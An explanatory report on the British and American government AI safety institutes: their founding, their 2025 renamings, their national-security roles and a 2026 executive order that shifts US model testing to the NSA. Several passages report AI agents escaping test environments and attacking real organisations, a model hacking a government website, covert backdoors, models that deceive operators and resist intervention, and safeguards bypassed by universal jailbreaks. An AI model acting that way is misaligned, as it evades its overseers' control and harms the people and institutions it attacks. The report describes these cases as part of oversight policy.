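# Government AI safety institutes, their turn to national security, and their likely role in a war

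## What the AI institutes were set up to do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to make them safer. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The British institute, UK AISI, was called the AI Safety Institute until it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. Both institutes started in civilian departments, and neither had the power to give companies orders.

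### Why governments wanted their own tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a report or answering a chemistry question. Which models count as frontier models changes every few months, so no fixed list exists. In its founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government acknowledged that the term is disputed and used it loosely for the cutting edge of the technology. The government also included in the institute's scope some narrow systems, which do a single task, if their potential for harm was high.

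In 2023 the handful of companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did most of the testing themselves. Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired the British team that became the institute, objected in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that this left firms "marking their own homework". The companies had no common standard for their tests, and outsiders had no way to check the results.

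The UK government had a further argument that bears more directly on war. It concluded that only governments could run tests on questions of national security, because some of these tests require classified information. For example, a tester needs such information to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a nerve agent would really help an attacker. This reasoning tied the institute to the security agencies before it had tested anything.

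The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presented the new bodies as a response to the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy. A technology is easiest to steer early, when nobody knows what it will do, and hard to steer once its effects are clear. Testing models as they appear is one way to learn about their effects sooner.

Governments knew very little about frontier AI. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field.

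### From taskforce to institute in London

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, as UKTN reported in *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, but for legal and accounting purposes the team was an ordinary part of DSIT, and ministers answered to Parliament for it. He called it a start-up inside government. Within eleven weeks it had hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profits, and signed up partners such as Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt.

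In November the government made the team permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The institute took on safety tests and research, while the department kept the Taskforce's other jobs of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023). UK AISI therefore began without a duty to promote AI, though ministers wrote that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain.

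Under its founding paper, the institute was to test advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The tests would cover whether a model could help malicious users with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation or getting weapons; its effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of its safeguards; and the chance of humans losing control of it. A fair part of this work was unrelated to military or intelligence matters.

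UK AISI had a small team for its work. In early 2024, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* listed two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. The institute's third progress report listed 23 technical researchers, and the institute hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Its *Fourth progress report* put the figure at over 30 and described the team as one of the largest of its kind in the world, mostly because so few people anywhere did this work. Money was less of a problem. The government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, provided the need continued, and gave the institute priority use of publicly funded supercomputers.

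### A smaller body inside a measurement agency

The US government put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's civilian measurement agency, which dates from 1901. NIST keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and observers credit it with setting American standards for encryption, mobile networks and the internet, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). This placement shaped the institute, because NIST works by measuring things and publishing methods that companies can choose to adopt, and it has little tradition of policing them.

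The institute was part of the same effort as President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source, gives the institute's first budget as $10 million, in March 2024. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that the budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the institute's British counterpart receives, although nearly all the leading developers are American.

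Besides testing models, the US institute was to write guidance for developers and work with allies on common standards. It also had a consortium through which companies, universities and other organisations could contribute to standards for measuring AI safety. The consortium opened in 2024 with about 200 members and later reached about 280. It is hard to tell whether it achieved much because, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

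### Testing by permission

Both institutes got access to models through voluntary agreements, which are contracts or memoranda under which a developer lets an institute examine its models without any legal duty to do so. In Britain the leading companies first pledged "priority access" to the Taskforce, and the government then said it would seek the same for the institute. The EA Crux Project dates the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024.

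The most valuable thing such an agreement can offer is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before release. The developer gives the testers access to a finished or nearly finished model, and they try to find out the most it can do, for instance how far it gets in a simulated break-in to a computer network. They report to the developer and their own government, and the developer decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it. The testers can test the model again after release, when new uses and new ways round the safeguards have come to light.

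Public access to the models was not enough for this testing. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester learns little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it explained that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed for this reason. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

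The UK government said from the beginning that UK AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. techUK (2024), the British technology trade body, likewise told its members that the tests were an early warning and that developers would still decide whether to release a system. The institute also planned to keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and to publish only selected results.

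Testing also has a scientific limit. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it cannot so easily show that the ability is missing, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. The British founding paper called this the "evaluation-capability gap" and made it a subject for research. A finding of "no serious danger" from either institute always meant only that its testers had found none with the access and time they had.

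### Two kinds of danger

Much of the argument about what the institutes are for turns on the difference between misuse and loss of control.

Misuse is when people deliberately use a model to do harm. For example, a criminal gang might get a model to write code that breaks into a hospital's computers, or a terrorist might get it to correct his mistakes in making a toxin. The model makes a hard task easier, so testers looking for misuse risk want to know how much it adds to what the person could have done without it, and whether its safeguards hold.

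Loss of control means a model acting outside human direction. The UK government said it was worried about models that could deceive human operators, copy themselves without help, and adapt when people try to intervene, and about the use of AI systems to build still more powerful ones. Testing for this risk involves studying what a model tends to do on its own as well as what it can do when asked.

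The first of these fits a security agency's existing work on hostile states, terrorists and hackers. Loss of control involves no enemy, and in 2023 the government attributed the worry to "some experts". One experiment can inform both questions, because a model that can move through a defended network on its own is useful to an attacker and would also be harder to contain if people lost control of it. But the people who read the result may care about only one of the two risks.

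### Security officials had a seat from the start

National security was part of the institutes' work from the start, before they took new names in 2025. The Frontier AI Taskforce named seven initial members of its advisory board in September 2023, and three were security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. The others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Matt Clifford, who represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit. The board went on to advise the institute. Under the founding paper of November 2023, UK AISI's scope covered both safety and security, and the institute was to draw on the expertise of the defence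 and national security community.

Those officials only advised, and the chain of authority ran through DSIT. The government wanted their help assessing threats from AI, which is different from equipping the armed forces with it.

The United States took a similar approach. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano, who had sat on the British board, as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) described his task as overseeing tests of models for national security concerns.

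Biden then set out the security role in a National Security Memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024. He made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary tests of frontier models, before and after release. Within 180 days, it was to seek tests of at least two such models before their release, to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or could behave maliciously on their own. He gave classified cyber tests to the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, and classified nuclear tests to the Department of Energy. Biden's successor kept the institute's central assignment. In June 2025 NIST (2025) described CAISI, too, as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing.

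### Enablers and brakes

One role that bodies like these could play in a war is that of an enabler, a body whose work makes military use of AI faster, easier or more effective. Suppose a government tester measures how well five models find flaws in software, and a military cyber unit uses the results to pick the best one. The tester has saved the unit months of work and so has been an enabler, even if it didn't mean to be.

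A brake is a body whose findings or authority delay, limit or stop a model's release or military use. A tester can be a brake even if it has no legal power over the developer. For example, it might find that an unreleased model will walk a beginner through making a nerve agent, and the developer might respond by holding the model back until it has repaired the safeguards.

A single test by an AI institute can delay a model's public release without slowing its military use, and can even encourage that use. If the test shows that the model is very good at breaking into networks, the developer may postpone the release, while a defence official who has read the same report may ask how soon his own people can have the model.

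### The names

The British government renamed its institute on 14 February 2025, though the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the change to January. The latest American name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The name probably follows from President Donald Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", which Dinner (2026) described in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The body's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists work under the name CAISI, which is still the more convenient name for the body when discussing its record since June 2025.

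| Date | Country | Name | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT |
| 7 September 2023 | UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT |
| November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Institute | DSIT |
| November 2023 | US | US AI Safety Institute | NIST |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | AI Security Institute | DSIT at first |
| June 2025 | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST |
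| By 12 October 2026 | US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST |

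## What the 2025 renamings changed in London and Washington

Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. UK AISI's research continued much as before. It dropped bias and added crime, but it kept studying how people might lose control of AI and has since put more money into that work. The American institute kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave it work that had little to do with danger, such as tracking foreign competition and opposing other countries' AI rules. The two institutes now differ most in their budgets and in how much they publish.

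### Kyle's speech in Munich

Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign policy officials. Days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and did not present his decision as following Washington. In a video report by Brooksl, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

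*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* lists three subjects for the institute's scientists: how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, how it is used in cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. In support, Kyle cited the institute's findings that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at doctoral level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers had found ways round the safeguards of every model they tried. He also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

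He also said the institute's staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias, because they were scientists and "not politicians".

The government named three security partners besides the Home Office. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of frontier models, those with both peaceful and harmful uses. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, would share its knowledge of attacks. The third partner was the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a government-backed research partnership.

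It is unclear how much of this was new. In Munich, Kyle said that the institute "will collaborate" with Dstl. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote as though the institute's scientists were already working closely with Dstl. That is plausible, because security officials had sat on the institute's advisory board since 2023.

In both texts Kyle described assessing threats, and he did not give the institute a role in choosing or approving models for the armed forces. But Dstl also does research for the armed forces, which may be as interested as officials worried about terrorists in a finding that a model is unusually good at chemistry.

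Kyle also instructed UK AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and run. The institute had always planned to publish only some of its findings, but Kyle told a defence audience that Britain would share the results of these tests with allied governments and could not discuss them in public. This is closer to how an intelligence agency works than to how a laboratory does.

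The renaming did not change the institute's power over companies. Kyle said its testing was "not a barrier to market access", and the institute could still restrain a developer only by persuading the developer or a minister.

### Whether the British work changed

Ministers insisted on continuity. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change" in the UK government's press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, he said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, agreed that it had concentrated on security from the start. But the press release also called the change a "reset", and MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit*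 (2025) presented it as a broader role.

The research agenda the institute published that spring is a better guide than either description. The law firm Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published* lists the agenda's six risk areas. The table matches these, and further research areas from the institute's website, to the subjects the institute covered in 2023 and 2024.

| Before the renaming | After the renaming |
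|---|---|
| Misuse for cyberattacks | Cyber misuse |
| Misuse for chemical and biological weapons | Dual-use science |
| Crime, as one part of misuse | Criminal misuse, with its own team |
| Loss of human control | Autonomous systems; alignment; control |
| Strength of safeguards | Safeguards |
| Manipulation and other effects on society | Human influence; societal resilience |
| Bias | No area of its own |

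Kyle was wrong about the institute's past work, at least on bias. In February 2024, techUK told its members that the institute's pre-deployment testing covered four subjects, including effects on society. The institute hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as a research director to lead that work. Two early case studies it summarised publicly dealt with misuse and bias. Some of the social research survived the renaming, and the institute still studies how AI might manipulate people or weaken society as it spreads. But its testers no longer examine whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others.

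His promise about the future has held up better, and the clearest evidence is the institute's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The day after the agenda came out, the AI Security Institute's alignment team published a post explaining its plans. The team was concerned with systems that act harmfully on their own, outside human control. It wrote that no known technical remedy would be reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

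The team wrote "safety case sketches". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and nuclear operators have long had to produce them. The team drafted such an argument for a promising alignment method and looked for the steps that nobody could yet support. It then tried to turn each gap into a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, so that people outside AI safety could work on it.

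The institute also paid others to do this research. In the summer of 2025 it opened a grant programme, the Alignment Project, with over £15 million. Universities, start-ups and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) puts the usual grant at £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute (2026) reported that 60 projects had won grants by 19 February 2026 and that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million.

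Applicants had to address one of two questions set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, or how to design systems that do not try. The institute framed both questions in terms of risks to "our collective security", so the vocabulary had changed, but the concerns were the same as in 2023.

The institute also kept publishing. In December 2025 it released a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of testing that spanned the renaming. Its main results appear in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9 per cent in 2023, and one model finished a task that can require up to ten years' experience. Models were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory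 work they could not previously have done. But the institute's testers now needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, compared with only minutes for an earlier generation of models.

Crime was the main addition to the institute's work. In July 2025 it was recruiting research engineers and a head for its criminal misuse work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists cybercrime, impersonation scams and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access) as activities that AI already supports. This work is more useful to the Home Office and the police than to the armed forces.

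The British institute still seemed worried about losing control of AI after "security" entered its name. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes both passages. Burnham then announced that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In 2023 ministers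 had attributed the worry about losing control to "some experts", but in 2026 the Prime Minister repeated it to a parliamentary committee on the institute's advice.

### Lutnick's six tasks

Unlike Kyle, who played down the British change, Lutnick emphasised the American one, calling the renamed institute "pro-innovation" and complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But much of what he then asked CAISI to do was familiar. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, lists six tasks.

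| CAISI's task from June 2025 | The earlier institute |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Wrote guidance for developers on safety |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks | Had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested for the same dangers |
| Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | No comparable founding task |
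| Look for backdoors, covert malicious behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No comparable founding task |
| Coordinate tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies | Shared the testing with the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy |
| Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards | Worked with allies on common standards |

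The second task is closest to the institute's original purpose, and it stayed almost the same. Agreements with developers were still voluntary. CAISI would still lead the unclassified tests, leaving the classified ones to agencies with the necessary clearances. Lutnick did narrow the scope of testing slightly. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had also asked the institute to test whether models could behave maliciously on their own, while Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Because of the words "such as", the list could include loss of control, but an official who wanted to stop such research could argue that nobody had yet demonstrated the risk. That argument would be much harder to make after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked real organisations.

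Lutnick did mention covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems, but only by those that adversaries made. One example is a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input triggers. An agency using a foreign model with a backdoor might not notice it until somebody triggered it. It is reasonable to look for such behaviour in foreign models, but a model from an American company can also act against its users. The British institute has the broader brief because it studies the problem in models from any country.

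The third task turned CAISI towards something like economic and technical intelligence. By comparing American and Chinese models, a government can learn which country is ahead, whether or not the models are dangerous. CAISI later published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. Lutnick also told CAISI to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Officials who decide which chips to withhold from China would want to know how good China's models are.

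CAISI's predecessor helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, to build a shared scientific basis for AI safety. Seven months later, CAISI had orders to defend American companies against other governments' rules. Allies that share test results with CAISI are now sharing them with a body that is also supposed to lobby against their laws.

A week after Lutnick's statement, Burkhardt confirmed to NIST's advisory committee that CAISI would remain within the agency (*NIST Announcements*, 2025).

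In July 2025 the White House gave CAISI more tasks in its AI Action Plan. It asked CAISI to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. NIST had also set up a consortium of companies and universities alongside the institute. The White House wanted its members to help build a science of AI measurement that would "promote the development of AI", FedScoop reported. NIST acted on this in May 2026, when it took "safety" out of the consortium's name as well and divided the work among six groups.

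Two of these groups are relevant to military and intelligence use. One shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risk. The other studies bias and other limitations of AI models with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. This second group covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and security weaknesses. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), NIST intends the effort to support the use of large language models in intelligence analysis. NIST's programme therefore does include bias after all, as a fault that could mislead an analyst. If the group succeeds, it will have acted as an enabler by making AI more useful to the intelligence agencies.

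CAISI's published output is harder to judge than UK AISI's because CAISI now publishes much less. The Associated Press reported that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. The 2025 renaming does not explain the halt, which came more than a year later, during the struggle over who should control the centre.

### Objections to the renamings, and the replies

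Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the Dstl partnership on the day the British government announced it. Khlaaf (2025) took it as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models are unfit for defence because attackers can exploit their flaws and may extract sensitive training data. She feared that the AI Security Institute would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and so declare the models safe before they were ready. In her view, only independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry, would be adequate.

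Some of this goes further than the evidence. Kyle had described an assessment of what models could do in science, and UK AISI does not certify systems as safe for any purpose. But a defence official who wants a model quickly could cite a government institute's tests of it, and few of the people he is trying to persuade would ask what the tests had covered. UK AISI also cannot meet Khlaaf's demand for insulation from industry, because it sees unreleased models only when their developers agree.

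A second group of critics objected to the subjects the institutes had dropped. UKTN reported that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was among them. Oduro, a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, argued that governments in both countries now study the harms that threaten the state and neglect some of the best-documented harms to people. They still cover child sexual abuse images because those are a crime, but no longer cover discrimination.

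Oduro's own account shows that social questions were losing ground in the United States well before 2025, under Biden, when the American institute still had "safety" in its name. At NIST's first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, the organisers proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked them to take up civil society's concerns, such as bias and discrimination, in every group. They did not, and they later turned the society group into one on "Safety & Security".

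In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle replied that Britain was addressing bias elsewhere. He pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and to its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they adopt. His reply answers the charge that the government had abandoned the subject, but not the narrower complaint that the testers with access to unreleased models no longer look for bias in them. In July 2026 the government abolished the department responsible for this work and divided its functions among other departments.

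Other observers thought the renaming had left the American institute largely intact. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* also records his condition that Congress should now give the centre enough resources and authority. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to make CAISI permanent, found that both versions of the institute had "many of the same functions".

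Carson and Obernolte were right about the testing, but it was less secure than they made it sound, because CAISI's tasks rested on a cabinet secretary's statement, which he or a successor could replace. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that at the January 2026 hearing where Obernolte spoke, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios supported putting CAISI into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards. A centre that worked mainly on standards would do less to judge whether new models were dangerous. In June the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill, which would also authorise funding for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

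### Money and staff

CAISI still has the $10 million a year it started with, although Lutnick and the White House have since asked it to assess foreign systems, follow international competition and represent American interests abroad, as well as do its testing. The Associated Press reported that UK AISI's budget is eight times as large, which would put it at roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year.

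The funding gap is likely to grow. Before the British Budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about $160 million, or sixteen times CAISI's annual budget. The effect depends on how long the money has to last. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, an increase of half over what the institute seems to have now.

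The Chancellor, John Healey, also allocated £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", as Professional Security (2026) reported. An AI agent carries out tasks with little human instruction, and it has gone rogue when it acts outside what its operators allowed. The issue was topical because it had emerged in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health website. The unit's money is separate from the institute's £120 million, and it will deal with incidents that have already happened, whereas UK AISI studies what models might do.

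Another £165 million went to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Ministers defended the package partly on economic grounds. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents better protection as a way to give investors confidence and "help drive adoption". The government had made the same argument when it founded the institute.

The contrast in staffing is similar but harder to quantify. In Munich Kyle called UK AISI the largest government team in the world devoted to understanding AI's capabilities and risks. In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that it was the "best-funded, best-resourced" institute of its kind (*PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). Both are the government's claims about itself, but the budget figures make them believable. The Associated Press called the American centre "tiny" and reported that it had lost staff and had no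 permanent leader. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

CAISI is small and has a long list of tasks, so it has to choose among them. Some of the tasks help officials compete with China, and others might delay an American product. Whoever sets CAISI's priorities can favour the first kind without formally dropping the second.

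### UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office

On 22 July 2026, Burnham's new government broke up DSIT, the science department, and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the public sector's adoption of AI moved with it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute had already shared a department with officials who promote AI, but it is now closer to the Prime Minister.

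Some of the institute's people also hold other posts in government. Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute, was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 she left these posts to become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Taskforce's job is to direct the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of the technology. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet.

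According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". Losing even a few specialists would hurt the institute, because its main asset is its researchers and companies would gladly hire them.

In return, the institute gained more direct access to the Prime Minister, who would lead Britain in a war. When its scientists wrote to Burnham in November 2026, he presented their conclusion to Parliament the next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. A Prime Minister could use the same direct contact to ask the institute for help with a military problem.

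## How White House and security officials took control of US model testing in 2026

The White House also drew its testing body, CAISI, closer in 2026. While Burnham repeated the British institute's warnings in public and promised it more money, President Trump's officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI kept testing models, but the public could no longer see the results. Trump gave the main new testing job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon.

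Two public presidential documents from June 2026 set out part of this change. Most other information about CAISI's year comes from current and former officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The White House has responded to their accounts only with general statements, and nobody has published the instructions the officials describe.

### A lost director and a deleted announcement

CAISI got a new director in April, a former Anthropic researcher, but the White House asked him to resign within days, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times. The Associated Press reported that the government fired him. Chris Fall replaced him. Some officials believed he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, the White House was judging candidates by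 which developer had employed them. That would rule out many of the best candidates, because much of the experience of testing frontier models is in the handful of companies that build them.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to people who spoke to the Journal. CAISI kept evaluating models, so the officials seem to have hidden the agreements without cancelling them. Still, developers deciding whom to deal with in Washington would have seen that the White House could overrule CAISI on its own announcements.

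The administration was divided over the order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described two plans under discussion in early May. One would have given the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, though some officials wanted only early access, without the power to block releases. The other, from the White House's cyber office, would have required the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, some officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

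The officials pressing for a bigger security role were Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. New models had strengthened their case. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could carry out cyberattacks, and the government, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, now had to consider who might get hold of such a system. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, warned that overzealous testing would slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it.

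Trump shared some of that worry. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he pulled a first version of the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and thought it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the revised version on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave three bodies 60 days to set up a new system for frontier models: the Treasury; the NSA, acting for the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks.

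Their first task was to build a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests of how good models are at cyber operations. The government would use the results to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Trump left this decision to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the Homeland Security agency and other Pentagon officials. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

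The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure who want to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Developers and officials choose these partners together, and the partners get access before the public release.

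Developers do not have to do any of this. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. He had also shortened the wait, as the draft he rejected allowed the government up to 90 days and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

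CAISI does not appear in the order. The Commerce Department's only role is through the director of NIST, whom the three lead bodies must consult on the design of the system. BGR noted that even this was missing from the May draft. NIST is also not among those the NSA director must consult before making his determination. NIST houses the government's most experienced testers of frontier models, but it can only comment on how the tests should work and has no guaranteed say in what the results mean for a particular model.

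| | CAISI's testing | The system under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others | Cyber capabilities |
| Who is in charge | CAISI, with other agencies for classified tests | Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security agency; the NSA director makes the determination |
| Role of the Commerce Department | Runs the tests | Consulted on the design through NIST |
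| Developer's part | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| Who sees the results | The developer, other agencies and, in selected cases, the public | Cleared officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

Suppose a new model can break into an electricity company's control systems. Under the older arrangement, CAISI would tell the developer and other agencies, and might later publish a report that outside researchers could check and dispute. Under the order, the NSA would compare the model with a secret threshold, and outsiders might at most notice that the developer had delayed the release.

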